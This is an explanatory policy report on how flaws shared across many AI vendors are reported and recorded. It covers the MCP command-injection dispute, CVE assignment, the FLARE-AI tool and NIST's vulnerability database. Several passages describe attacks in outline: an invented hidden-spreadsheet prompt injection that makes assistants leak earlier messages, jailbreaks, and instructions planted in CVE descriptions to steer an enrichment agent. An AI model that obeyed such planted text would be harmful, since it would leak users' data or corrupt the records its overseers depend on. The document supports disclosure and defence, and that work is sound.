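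However, the policy covers only the official kits. It does not provide for telling the makers of products such as LiteLLM or LangFlow before publication, and those makers would need time to install the new kit and test their settings pages. Like Meta's repair of Llama Stack, a published fix would also give attackers a hint. A reporter or coordinator would therefore want to warn the makers of the largest exposed products early, as Intel did with some of its customers in 2017.

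If each product's developer is responsible, the reporter has to find every product that lets outsiders influence the command. A list of products that use MCP would be far too broad, because it doesn't show what each product does with its users' input. OX refers to more than 200 open-source projects, several times the number of reports it made. Companies with the same mistake in their internal tools would receive no warning.

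The choice also affects when to publish. Of the ten products in the table in OX's main post, three had a patch, one had a warning, and the flaw had only been reported in the other six. Publishing put users of those six at risk, but waiting for every maintainer could have delayed publication indefinitely. OX doesn't mention a coordinator in its accounts. A coordinator could have pressed LangFlow's maintainers for an answer, but could not have made Anthropic accept responsibility.

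### One cause, many CVEs

OX's advisory lists 12 CVEs for OX's own findings and five that other researchers had obtained for what OX considers the same underlying problem. None of the 17 covers the official kits. The kits' maintainers get CVEs through GitHub when they publish a security notice, so they had no reason to request one for behaviour they consider intentional.

Separate identifiers are useful when each product needs its own fix. A company that runs LiteLLM can look up CVE-2026-30623 and learn that it needs version 1.83.7. A single CVE for the kits would have triggered alerts for every product that contains one, including the many that use it safely.

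But the common cause had no identifier of its own, so people began to use LiteLLM's, CVE-2026-30623, to refer to it. llmist's *MCP Security* describes CVE-2026-30623 as a flaw across four official kits. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) advises readers to install a patch once Anthropic confirms one. A LiteLLM user who followed that advice would wait for a patch that Anthropic had declined to make, even though LiteLLM's own fix would solve the problem.

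OX also mixed up its identifiers. Its main post lists the same CVE for Bisheng and Jaaz, but its advisory lists CVE-2026-30616 for Jaaz. A Jaaz user who searched for the number in the main post could end up reading about Bisheng, which the post lists as patched.

The number of CVEs is also a poor measure of how many products have the weakness. Letta and LangFlow have no CVEs, although OX ran commands on both. The programming tools that ask for approval have none from OX's research because their makers don't count the behaviour as a vulnerability. Whether a product gets a CVE therefore depends partly on who its maker thinks is responsible, which is the point in dispute.

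A CERT/CC note like the one on chatbot jailbreaks could have described the common cause once, linked the separate CVEs and listed the products without a CVE, including those whose makers had rejected the report. CERT/CC's machine-readable format has no status for products that behave as their makers intend but are unsafe in some uses, and a note on MCP would have needed one.

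## FLARE-AI: one report sent to every affected party

When Anthropic called the behaviour of its MCP kits "expected", OX Security had nobody obvious to appeal to, and it had to contact the maintainers of each vulnerable product separately. Since 2024, researchers have proposed reporting systems for AI flaws that address one or both problems. The most developed is FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), a free web tool released in June 2026 that turns one completed form into a report for many recipients.

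### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

In 2024, Cattell and colleagues proposed Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, a process in which each report is judged against the developer's own description of its model. Many developers already publish such a description, known as a model card. Under the proposal, the card would have to state the model's intent, meaning its purpose and how well it should perform, and its scope, which mainly lists known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within a year.

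One of their examples is a program that detects malicious software. Its card might state that it will flag at most 0.1% of a customer's harmless files and miss at most 10% of malicious ones. A customer who reports a single missed file has not found a flaw, but one whose data show that the program misses 20% of malicious files probably has.

The reporter submits sample inputs and the outputs the model should not have produced. The developer first checks whether the samples support the claim, and then whether the behaviour contradicts the card. It can also object that the samples are unrepresentative. If the developer rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at confidential data that the developer won't show the reporter. Accepted flaws would go on a list called Common Flaws and Exposures, modelled on CVE. The system would keep the samples and retest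 the model periodically, because a later version may bring the flaw back.

This works less well for flaws that several companies share. Cattell and colleagues contrast Meta's extensive model card for Llama 2 with Mistral's sparse one for a model it expected others to adapt. The same jailbreak could therefore count as a flaw in Llama 2 but not in Mistral's model, and the list would include it only for Llama 2.

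The proposal partly deals with this through a "common use" clause. If enough people use a model for something its card doesn't mention, the developer has to add that use to the card and accept reports about it. Cattell and colleagues don't specify the threshold. The panel could also recommend publishing a harmful flaw that falls outside the card.

They planned to try the process at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference, with real model cards, developers who answered reports and a panel for disputes. Longpre and colleagues, who later built FLARE-AI, write that the event showed structured testing by outsiders is feasible at scale. But the developers there had presumably agreed to take part, so the event is weak evidence of how a company would respond to a panel it had not chosen.

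### Routing reports by tag

A panel can decide whether one developer has to accept a report, but the other affected developers still need to hear about it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes a way to reach them, taken from earlier work by Longpre and others. A disclosure centre would receive reports in a standard format with tags, and organisations would subscribe to the tags that concern them. Meta might subscribe to "Llama 3.3", and a government agency to "Impacts: Cybersecurity".

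With tags, the reporter doesn't need to know who is affected. A company that runs its own copy of Llama 3.3 could subscribe to the same tag as Meta, so the warning could reach operators Meta has never heard of. But a competitor whose model has the same weakness would probably not subscribe to "Llama 3.3". It would receive the report only if it subscribed to a tag for the type of attack and the reporter chose that tag. The centre would also have to vet its subscribers, since an attacker would find the "Llama 3.3" reports just as useful.

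### Twelve ways to report a flaw

Before designing FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and databases of AI failures. Eight are set up to coordinate with other organisations, nine offer a way to make a flaw public, and three accept anonymous reports. The table compares seven of the 12 with FLARE-AI.

| System | Accepts reports about | Required fields | Fields in total | Anonymous reports |
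|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Its own systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google's AI bug bounty | Its own systems | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Its own systems | 4 | 7 | No |
| CERT/CC | Any system | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA's incident form | Any system | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS, a collection of attacks on AI | Any system | 15 | 53 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Any system | 7 | 19 | Yes |
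| FLARE-AI | Any system | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

A researcher reporting the same flaw to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and CERT/CC has to fill in at least 30 required fields across four forms. Several researchers who had found flaws affecting more than one developer asked Longpre and colleagues where to report them, and the answer was often "in several places". Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting systems, and even fewer knew about CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE.

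The figure of eight systems that coordinate is less encouraging than it sounds, because a system counts if its operator has a policy on coordinated disclosure and a process for sharing reports with others, such as affected companies or governments. Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's security programmes all meet this criterion, even though evidence that developers warn competitors is lacking.

Another gap directly affects embargoes. Recipients of reports said they urgently need to know whether the reporter has already published the flaw or is about to, but only CERT/CC's and Google's forms include this question.

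Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues showed prototypes of their form to 49 experts from 32 organisations. Security researchers used the prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier. The researchers wanted a short form, while the developers and coordinators who would receive the reports wanted more detail. The developers consulted included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but not Mistral, DeepSeek or xAI, whose chatbots all appeared in CERT/CC's jailbreak note of April 2025. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that they consulted mainly North American and European organisations.

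### What the form asks

FLARE-AI accepts any kind of flaw and begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

If the answer to the last question is yes, the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. The other two answers determine whether the form treats the report as an incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard, and which further questions appear. For example, a reporter who says nobody could misuse the flaw doesn't have to answer questions about attackers.

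A reporter must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. The optional ones include the steps to reproduce the flaw, the number of successful attempts, an identifier for the conversation and the reporter's plans for publication. Some came out of the consultation. For example, academics pointed out that a chatbot's flattery may do little harm to one person but a lot across millions of users, so the form has separate fields for severity to individuals and to society.

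FLARE-AI then produces a machine-readable file in JSON-LD, a format that labels each piece of information and links related pieces, such as a model and its developer. Software can convert the file for CERT/CC, CISA, the CVE system or databases of AI failures. The reporter can download the file or choose recipients from a suggested list. FLARE-AI sends the report to them by email or through a direct connection to their systems, and by default it keeps no copy.

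The conversion is only as accurate as the reporter's entries. The sample report that Longpre and colleagues publish lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected model, but according to its description, the attack extracted parts of two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. OpenAI would receive the report either way, but software that sorts reports by the model field would file it under the wrong model.

### One flaw in three companies' models

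Suppose a researcher called Mara discovers that text in a hidden spreadsheet column can make an AI assistant leak the user's earlier messages. The trick works on models from three invented companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar. With FLARE-AI fully running, her report might go like this:

1. Mara answers that the flaw has caused no harm yet, that someone could misuse it, and that it doesn't involve child abuse material. The form treats it as a vulnerability.
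2. She selects Alder's and Birch's models. She used Cedar's through another company's product and can't tell which model it was, so she marks it as unknown.
3. She attaches the spreadsheet and notes that the attack worked in 16 of 20 attempts on Alder's model, 11 of 20 on Birch's and 4 of 20 on Cedar's. She plans to publish in 60 days.
4. The tool suggests sending the report to the three companies, CERT/CC and a public database of AI incidents. Mara removes the database, because there has been no incident and the flaw is still open.
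5. Alder's software reads the file and opens a case, and Birch gets an email. Cedar has not agreed to receive reports from FLARE-AI, so Mara downloads the file and sends it to Cedar herself.

Mara has described the flaw once, and all three companies get the same evidence on the same day. In CERT/CC's jailbreak case, 33 days passed between the first warning and the last.

Of the three companies, Alder has a fix after ten days and wants to announce it, Birch asks for four months to retrain its model, and Cedar doesn't answer. If Alder explains what it fixed, attackers can try the same trick on Birch's users. The report has a field for Mara's publication date, but the companies don't have to keep to it. The design lets recipients send status updates to the reporter and coordinators, but nobody is responsible for pressing Cedar for one or checking that Alder's fix works.

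CERT/CC could take on much of this work. Longpre and colleagues say that reports of flaws affecting many systems should trigger CERT/CC's process for multi-party cases. CERT/CC could then bring the three companies together on VINCE and set a disclosure date. But it already turns down some valid reports for lack of staff, and it could turn down more if the number of reports grows. If it turned down Mara's, she would have to negotiate with the companies herself.

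A fourth company, Dogwood, may have the same weakness but not receive the report, because FLARE-AI suggests developers based on the models a reporter names, and Mara never tested Dogwood's. Longpre and colleagues hope that reports in shared databases will help other developers recognise similar risks, but Mara had good reason to keep hers out of a public database until there was a fix. FLARE-AI would not have found the copies of vLLM's code in SGLang either. Its creators leave for future work flaws that spread through fine-tuning, shared training data or dependence on another company's model.

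### What AI companies agree to accept

Even if FLARE-AI delivers a report, the recipient may not consider the flaw its responsibility. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies. The companies came from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm. The researchers looked for policies on company websites and bug bounty platforms and through search engines, and used archived versions of the policies to trace changes up to August 2025.

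They found no way to report a flaw at 96 of the companies, or 36%. Another 21, or 8%, offered only a contact address or similar channel, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and 40% ran a bug bounty. Just 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies, and some of those did so only to exclude them. Among companies that provide models, about half mentioned AI flaws, and only 8% had no reporting channel.

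The policies differ most on the flaws that competing models are likely to share. The table shows how often the policies declared each type of flaw eligible or ineligible.

| Type of flaw | Eligible | Ineligible |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (planted text that changes what a model does) | 10 | 4 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning (tampering with training data) | 6 | 1 |
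| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are too small for the exact proportions to mean much, but the pattern is plausible. Companies accept reports of flaws that expose data or their own intellectual property, and often refuse reports of flaws that make a model say something it shouldn't. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely.

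Mara's spreadsheet attack leaks data, so many companies would probably accept a report of it. If she had instead found a jailbreak that worked on the same three models, Alder might investigate it while Birch closed the case as ineligible. FLARE-AI defines flaws broadly enough for the jailbreak report to reach Birch, but it doesn't change Birch's policy.

A policy also shows only what a company promises, which may differ from what it does. Cursor's policy does not mention AI flaws, yet Piao and colleagues note that Cursor has fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. They could not see the terms of private bounty programmes, and they may have missed a contact address for some of the 96 companies, though they point out that someone with a flaw to report would probably miss it too.

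They also recommend that companies whose products run on someone else's model either forward relevant reports to the model's developer or say which model they use. This would help Mara with Cedar, since she could at least find out which model she had tested.

### Legal protection for researchers

A researcher who tests three companies' models may break three sets of terms of service. The usual protection is a safe harbour clause, the promise to good-faith researchers that CISA and other agencies recommended in July 2026. Piao and colleagues found such a clause in 67% of the policies that mention AI flaws and 18% of those that don't. By these figures, about a fifth of all 264 companies offered one.

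In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, introduced a standard promise that companies can make to AI researchers. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026), a company that adopts the promise treats good-faith AI research as authorised and refrains from legal action. The company also exempts researchers from some of its terms of service and supports them if a third party makes a claim over authorised research. HackerOne had offered a similar promise for ordinary software since 2022, but AI testing often involves methods and results that don't fit that promise well.

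The new promise is voluntary and covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls. A maker of programming tools could therefore authorise Mara to test its own product but not the Cedar model inside it. If Cedar objected, the promised support might help Mara, but it is much weaker than permission from Cedar.

Sending one report to everyone can make this problem worse. If Alder and Birch have adopted the promise but Cedar has not, Mara's report still gives Cedar a detailed account of how she tested its model, and perhaps her email address. The experts whom Longpre and colleagues consulted noticed a related danger in the form, where the section title "Policy violations" sounded as if the reporter was admitting to a violation. The section is now called "Potential policy violations".

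Mara could leave out her contact details, but then the companies couldn't ask her questions or agree on a disclosure date with her. She might do better to report anonymously to Cedar alone, or to ask CERT/CC to contact Cedar for her.

Longpre and colleagues accept that a reporting tool can't settle who is liable for what, and they call safe harbour protection essential. They describe US copyright law's exemptions for research on protected systems as limited. A company's promise of safe harbour doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies, though written permission should help a researcher accused of unauthorised access.

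### Objections to one report for everyone

A collection of unfixed AI flaws would be valuable to attackers. Longpre and colleagues reply that FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally and that reporters decide who receives them. This removes the most obvious target, but every recipient still has a copy, and, as in an embargo, each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. The tool offers dozens of possible recipients, so reporters may select too many. It limits the damage from a leak by giving technical details to developers and only public information to incident databases.

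Duplicates are also harder to spot without a central record. During the consultation, security researchers warned that reports with slightly different wording could flood the system, and suggested software that recognises similar ones. But a tool that keeps no reports can't compare a new one with earlier ones. If five people report Mara's flaw, each company has to work out for itself that the reports describe the same flaw.

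The convenience that helps Mara would also help someone send worthless reports to twenty companies at once. Specialists quoted in El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas* expect that irrelevant reports will be hard to filter out and that the platform will need the backing of bodies with enough authority to confirm cases. El Destape also reports that other specialists can verify each report before it goes to developers. The design Longpre and colleagues describe has no such step, and adding one would mean storing reports while the specialists checked them.

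Small developers may struggle for a different reason. Longpre and colleagues concede that large companies can connect their systems to FLARE-AI more easily, while small ones face higher costs. They reply that adoption is voluntary. Email delivery probably helps more, since a company needs only a working address to receive a report. Reproducing the flaw and deciding what to do takes more work than receiving the report. A small developer might save time if the report includes the model version and the steps to reproduce the problem.

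Competition between developers strengthens the case for FLARE-AI. A developer gains little from warning a rival, and Longpre and colleagues think this leaves some flaws unfixed in other companies' systems. With FLARE-AI, the reporter warns the rival directly, so the developer doesn't have to cooperate. But the terms of a bounty programme may stop the reporter from telling anyone else, and a reporting form can't change those terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave raised this problem about jailbreaks.

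The most serious gap is the lack of evidence that the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs. The sessions with security researchers revealed confusing terms and missing options, which the designers then corrected. The sessions did not measure how many more people would report flaws with the tool, or how long developers took to respond. Longpre and colleagues list these questions as future research.

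A fairly simple test would randomly assign researchers who have found flaws affecting several developers to use either FLARE-AI or the existing forms. The organisers could then count how many affected developers each group reached and how many days each repair took. FLARE-AI would probably reach more developers, but it might shorten repairs only slightly, because repair time depends mostly on what developers do after the report arrives.

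### Adoption since June 2026

According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026), FLARE-AI began as a demonstration that sent reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, while its developers worked with those organisations to bring routing fully online. Until then, a reporter could use it to write a report and find the right contacts, but might still have to send most copies by hand. There seems to be no public count of the reports it has delivered since, or public list of the AI companies that now receive them automatically.

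CERT/CC is the most important partner for flaws that several companies share, because it can take over a case once the report arrives. Two of its staff members co-wrote the FLARE-AI paper. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes FLARE-AI and CERT/CC as possible links in a reporting chain with the clearinghouse that the US government has called for, but it mentions no agreement to pass reports between them.

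A US bill would go further and have NIST write standards for reporting AI flaws and maintain a central database, according to El Destape. Such a database could show that several people had found the same flaw in different companies' models. But it would need strict access rules, because it could become the store of unfixed flaws that FLARE-AI was designed to avoid.

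## The National Vulnerability Database: how NIST records flaws and what it leaves out

NIST already records security flaws centrally in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), but the database's format suits many AI tools better than it suits hosted chatbots. Since April 2026, NIST has also no longer tried to complete every record, even for vulnerabilities that fit the format.

### How NIST completes a record

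The NVD automatically copies new CVE records within about an hour, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). Analysts who work for a NIST contractor then enrich the records by filling in several fields. This work matters because CVE records can lack basic information. For example, the record for Modular's Max Server, one of the inference servers in the ShadowMQ case, originally gave only "n/a" for the vendor and product.

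One field is the severity score, which a company's patching system can use to set repair deadlines automatically.

Another field gives the type of weakness, taken from a standard list called Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Unsafe unpacking of data, the mistake behind ShadowMQ, is CWE-502. A security team can use this field to find every vulnerability of that type in the software it runs. Once each ShadowMQ vulnerability had its own record, searching for CWE-502 among inference servers would also have been a quick way to connect them.

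Analysts spend the most time on product names. They use NIST's dictionary of standardised names, called Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), to state which versions and configurations of a product are vulnerable. Scanners need these statements to match a vulnerability to a company's installed software. CISA has run its own enrichment programme since May 2024, but stopped writing these statements in December 2024, partly because they took so long. NIST is now the only part of the US government that provides them.

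Analysts also add links to advisories and other public sources, which a patching system can attach to the repair request.

Severity scores can differ depending on who assigns them. The Office of Inspector General had its own specialists score 69 vulnerabilities, with two people working separately on each. They chose identical ratings for only eight, or 12%. This was a strict test, because each pair had to agree on all eight ratings that make up a score. If two people agreed on each rating 77% of the time, independently of the other ratings, they would agree on all eight only about 12% of the time. NIST replied that its analysts train for several months and that it double-checks their scores. Still, experienced organisations also disagree, as CISA and Snyk did over Llama Stack.

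### A jailbreak in the same form

The chatbot jailbreaks in CERT/CC's April 2025 note had no CVE identifier, so the NVD had no record to copy. If someone had issued an identifier, a NIST analyst would have had the same fields to fill in as for Modular's server.

| Field | Modular Max Server | A jailbreak that works on several hosted chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-2025-60455 | One for each service, or one for all of them, although they may share no code |
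| Severity score | 8.4 | 0 or about 5, depending on what counts as damage |
| Weakness type | Unsafe unpacking of data | An approximate match at best |
| Product | Modular's Max Server | A website, an API or another company's product that uses the model |
| Version | Those before the fix | Often unknown outside the company, and liable to change without notice |
| Links | The advisory and the fixed code | A public notice, with no patch to install |

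The first problem with recording AI flaws is in the product and version fields. A provider could give dates instead of version numbers, but a scanner that checks a company's installed software would have little to compare them with if staff use the chatbot in a web browser.

The severity score fails for a different reason. The scoring system rates damage to the confidentiality of data, the integrity of data and the availability of the service. In version 3.1, which the Inspector General's specialists used, each kind of damage can be none, low or high, worth 0, 0.22 or 0.56. The formula combines them as

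1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)

and if the result is 0, the severity score is 0, however easy the attack is.

A jailbreak that makes a chatbot explain how to prepare a poison exposes no private data, alters no files and leaves the service running, so it scores 0. An analyst could argue that getting past the model's rules slightly damages integrity, which would raise the score to 5.3, or medium, for the easiest kind of attack. Neither score reflects what someone might do with the poison. The biased model in Cattell and colleagues' example would also score 0.

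AI flaws that leak data fit the formula better. Mara's spreadsheet attack would score 6.5 if the user had to open the file and the loss of confidentiality was high. But her attack worked much more often on one company's model than on another's. The formula includes a rating for how difficult an attack is, but not for how often it works.

The weakness type is probably the easiest field to extend. MITRE added an entry for prompt injection to the CWE list in 2024 and could add others as researchers agree on what to call them.

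Changing the remaining fields might not be worth the effort for hosted chatbots. Companies use the NVD mainly to find out which updates to install, and customers of a hosted service have none to install. A bank might want to turn off file uploads until its provider fixes a leak, but a short notice like CERT/CC's would be enough for that. Models with published weights suit the NVD better, because each operator runs a copy with a name and often a version, and has to replace it without the developer's help.

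### The April 2026 decision

Until this year, NIST aimed to enrich every CVE record. On 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) announced that it would give priority to certain groups. *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* (2026), a post by a project that promotes vulnerability disclosure, lists them:

- vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue of those that attackers are known to have used
- vulnerabilities in software that the federal government uses
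- vulnerabilities in critical software, as a 2021 executive order defines it

All other vulnerabilities still get an entry, but NIST labels them "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". It moved the unfinished records from before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. It also stopped routinely calculating its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the record has already provided one. Anyone can email NIST to request enrichment of a particular record, and NIST will schedule it "as resources allow".

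NIST attributes the decision to growth in submissions, which rose 263% from 2020 to 2025. Submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year. At that rate, it would enrich fewer than half of the roughly 96,000 new records that a forecasting site projects for 2026, according to SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026).

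The Office of Inspector General puts more of the blame on NIST's management. The backlog began in February 2024, when NIST's contract for analysts lapsed. Managers had known since July 2022 that they would need a new contractor. CISA had also stopped funding the NVD, after paying nearly $3.8 million, about half its budget, in the 2023 financial year. NIST then promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. To do that, it would have had to complete about 6,200 records a month, but it has never completed more than 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 records in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025. AI tools that find vulnerabilities have probably made it harder to catch up, but they didn't cause the original delay.

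#### What it means for AI tools

When an AI tool falls outside the three groups, other organisations have to complete its record. They can usually provide a score. By August 2025, nearly 80% of the organisations in the CVE programme included scores in their submissions, and CISA scored the rest. Product names are harder to supply, because even large vendors have struggled to write them in NIST's format. A scanner that relies on those names could therefore miss a vulnerability in an inference server even if it is rated critical.

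It is hard to predict which AI tools will get priority. NIST's 2021 categories of critical software include operating systems, web browsers and backup software, but none is specifically for AI. A widely used inference server such as vLLM might qualify because a federal agency runs it, while a smaller project that copied its code might not. NIST could then complete the record for vLLM and leave the other unfinished, although both projects contain the same flaw.

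NIST prioritizes vulnerabilities that attackers have already used, but this comes too late for the first victims. Sysdig's decoy LMDeploy server came under attack within 13 hours of GitHub's advisory. NIST also took longer than one weekday, which the Office of Inspector General considered a reasonable time to enrich such a vulnerability, in 34% of the 226 cases examined. Spending less time on other records should help NIST enrich these faster.

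*NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* points out that an unfinished record can also make a vulnerability that a company has fixed look unresolved to auditors and customers who see only a scanner's results. Scanners also produce false alarms when the data are wrong, and companies sometimes blame these on the researcher who reported the vulnerability.

### The August 2026 request for information

On 12 August 2026, NIST asked the public how to modernise the NVD "in the Age of Artificial Intelligence" (91 FR 52042). The request contained 30 questions (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*), and comments were due by 13 October. About a month earlier, the government had launched the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. CyberScoop's *NIST wants to overhaul its vulnerability database for the AI age* noted that nobody had explained how the clearinghouse would work with the NVD.

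Some of NIST's questions concern the fields that suit hosted AI badly. NIST asks whether today's identifiers, product names and severity scores are still adequate in an "AI-driven environment", as ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026) summarises it. In question 3(d), NIST asks how the NVD could work better with other systems, and lists vulnerability disclosure programmes as its first example. NIST also asks what else it and others could do to spread information about vulnerabilities, in a question quoted in Health-ISAC's *H-ISAC TLP White Hacking Healthcare August 13, 2026* (2026).

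The request seems to treat AI as a tool for attackers and defenders, not as a product that can itself have flaws. In ANSI's outline of the seven subject areas, AI helps people rank vulnerabilities, write fixes and check new code. *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* quotes passages that warn about attackers using AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities. Neither account mentions a question about jailbreaks, biased models or hosted services that change without notice, though commenters could raise these under identifiers or scoring.

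NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future* describes V-etalon, a tool under development that uses AI to help enrich records. NIST has also begun to revise the CPE rules for naming products, and held a workshop on them in June. It wants the names to work better for hardware and to reflect more than a decade of use. The document doesn't mention names for hosted models.

NIST's *ITL AI Webinar* (2026), scheduled for 17 September, was to cover the design of an AI agent that enriches NVD records, the problems that arose and early results. As *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* warns, attackers can influence the wording of CVE descriptions, so they could attack the agent through prompt injection, hiding instructions in the descriptions for it to follow.

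### Should NIST go on enriching records?

Public responses to the request disagree about what NIST's job should be. *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, is the response from the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, and the Software Safety Institute. It goes well beyond the NVD, proposing four structural changes to rebuild the CVE ecosystem.

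An earlier proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads*, would separate the creation of identifiers from other work on vulnerabilities. It also calls for funding from several governments, philanthropies and industry, and for governments outside the US to share in governance. Separating identifiers could help with AI flaws because researchers and companies could refer to a jailbreak by the same number even without agreeing on a product name or score for it.

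Tod Beardsley, a CVE programme board member who used to work at CISA, suggests in runZero's *Simmering in the hot alphabet soup of vuln management* (2026) that people use the request to tell NIST whether it should continue enrichment at all, since CISA now does most of the same work. But he adds that CISA has had funding problems of its own, and a second programme might be useful if one of them fails.

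The Office of Inspector General is more critical of the overlap. It counted at least 21,000 cases in which NIST and CISA did the same task on the same vulnerability, at a cost to NIST of about $200,000. That is a modest price for some 20 months of backup, but the two programmes used the same contractor and didn't coordinate their work. NIST would do better to concentrate on product names, which CISA gave up, and leave most scores to others.

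*NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* argues for keeping the NVD at the centre because compliance rules refer to it. The post recommends that NIST publish error rates, label each field to show whether a person has reviewed it, and give people a way to correct mistakes. Karthik Swarnam of the security company ArmorCode expects software to become the main user of NVD data, according to IT Brief New Zealand. If he is right, labels and error rates will matter more, because a program is less likely than an experienced analyst to catch a wrong product name.

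These proposals could all improve records for AI software such as inference servers, but none directly addresses how to record a flaw in a model's behaviour.

### CISA's "quality era"

NIST's analysts depend on the CVE records they receive. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a framework that CISA published in September 2026 for improving those records. By 18 September, the CVE programme had published more than 67,000 records that year, while the Inspector General had projected more than 60,000 for the whole of 2026.

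CISA wants to move the programme from a "Growth Era" to a "Quality Era", and proposes ways to measure its governance, participation, technical systems and records. According to SC Media, the governance measures include how promptly the programme makes decisions, and the participation measures include the number of active organisations that can assign identifiers. CISA wants the records to be complete, accurate, timely and useful to defenders.

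*CISA's CVE program shake-up* (IT Pro, 2026) reports that the framework sets no deadlines. In *How CISA plans to shake up the CVE program* (IT Pro), Ronald Lewis of the security company Black Duck asks what error rate would be acceptable and how quickly organisations should respond to submissions. Without such figures, it will be hard to tell in a year whether the records have improved. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that experts also criticised CISA for not releasing baseline measurements and for leaving out software identifiers. The missing identifiers matter for AI tools because even a complete description doesn't help a scanner that can't recognise the product.

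On 3 December 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, joined CISA and MITRE at the top level of the CVE programme, as Infosecurity Magazine's *ENISA Joins CISA and MITRE As Top-Level Root in the CVE Program* reports. ENISA can now recruit and oversee European organisations that assign CVE identifiers. This could make it easier for a European AI company to get identifiers for flaws in its software, but ENISA must apply the programme's common rules, so it can't decide on its own to give jailbreaks identifiers.

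### Bills to add AI vulnerabilities

Congress has considered requiring NIST to cover AI vulnerabilities in the NVD. In May 2024, Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required NIST to update the NVD to track AI vulnerabilities, and CISA to update the CVE programme or create another process to do the same. In September 2024, a House committee approved the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, which also directed NIST to add AI vulnerabilities to the NVD. Neither bill became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. The newer bill that El Destape describes would instead have NIST maintain a central database of AI flaws.

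The Senate bill had the advantage of covering both the CVE programme and the NVD. The NVD gets most of its records from CVE, so changing the NVD's fields achieves little if CVE doesn't issue an identifier for a flaw. Both bills came at a bad time. When the House committee voted, NIST was about to miss its own deadline for clearing the backlog of ordinary vulnerabilities, and it didn't have a fully trained team of analysts until November.

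NIST might be able to include more AI flaws without a new law. The Office of Inspector General found no specific legal requirements for how NIST must govern the NVD or what results it must produce. NIST would still need the analysts, and it would have to find another source for the flaws if the CVE programme did not accept them. For now, NIST is dealing with harmful AI behaviour outside the NVD. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, it may add a section on misuse and malfunction to its main guide for responding to incidents.

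## What NIST has written on reporting AI flaws, and what it could write

NIST also gives voluntary advice on reporting problems with AI. Most of it concerns what an organisation should do about its own systems or after an incident. NIST has not set out who should warn the other developers when several companies' models share a flaw. In 2026 it began planning guidance that could cover this.

### Guidance from 2023 to 2025

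NIST wrote *Recommendations for Federal Vulnerability Disclosure Guidelines* (SP 800-216), finalized in May 2023, because a 2020 law on connected devices required it. It advises federal agencies to set up offices that handle vulnerability reports, with a central body to coordinate them. The advice covers "all software, hardware, and digital services under federal control", which would include a chatbot on an agency's website. If several agencies ran the same chatbot, the central body could pass one report to all of them. But SP 800-216 deals only with security vulnerabilities in government systems, so it doesn't help a researcher who has found a biased model or a developer who wonders whether to warn a rival.

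The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is NIST's general guide to the risks of AI. It recommends that incidents and errors be "communicated to relevant AI actors, including affected communities". A competitor whose model has the same weakness could be a relevant actor, but NIST leaves each company to decide that. Version 1.0 is final, although the White House told NIST in July 2025 to revise it.

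In July 2024, NIST added a profile that applies the framework to generative AI, meaning models that produce content such as text and images. NIST acknowledged in the profile that no formal channels existed for reporting AI incidents. It suggested that organisations decide what an incident report must include at minimum, such as the reporter, the date, a description and the people affected. This is the closest NIST has come to a report format. Its examples don't include the model's version or whether other companies' models respond the same way, so a recipient could not tell from such a report that other models have the same flaw.

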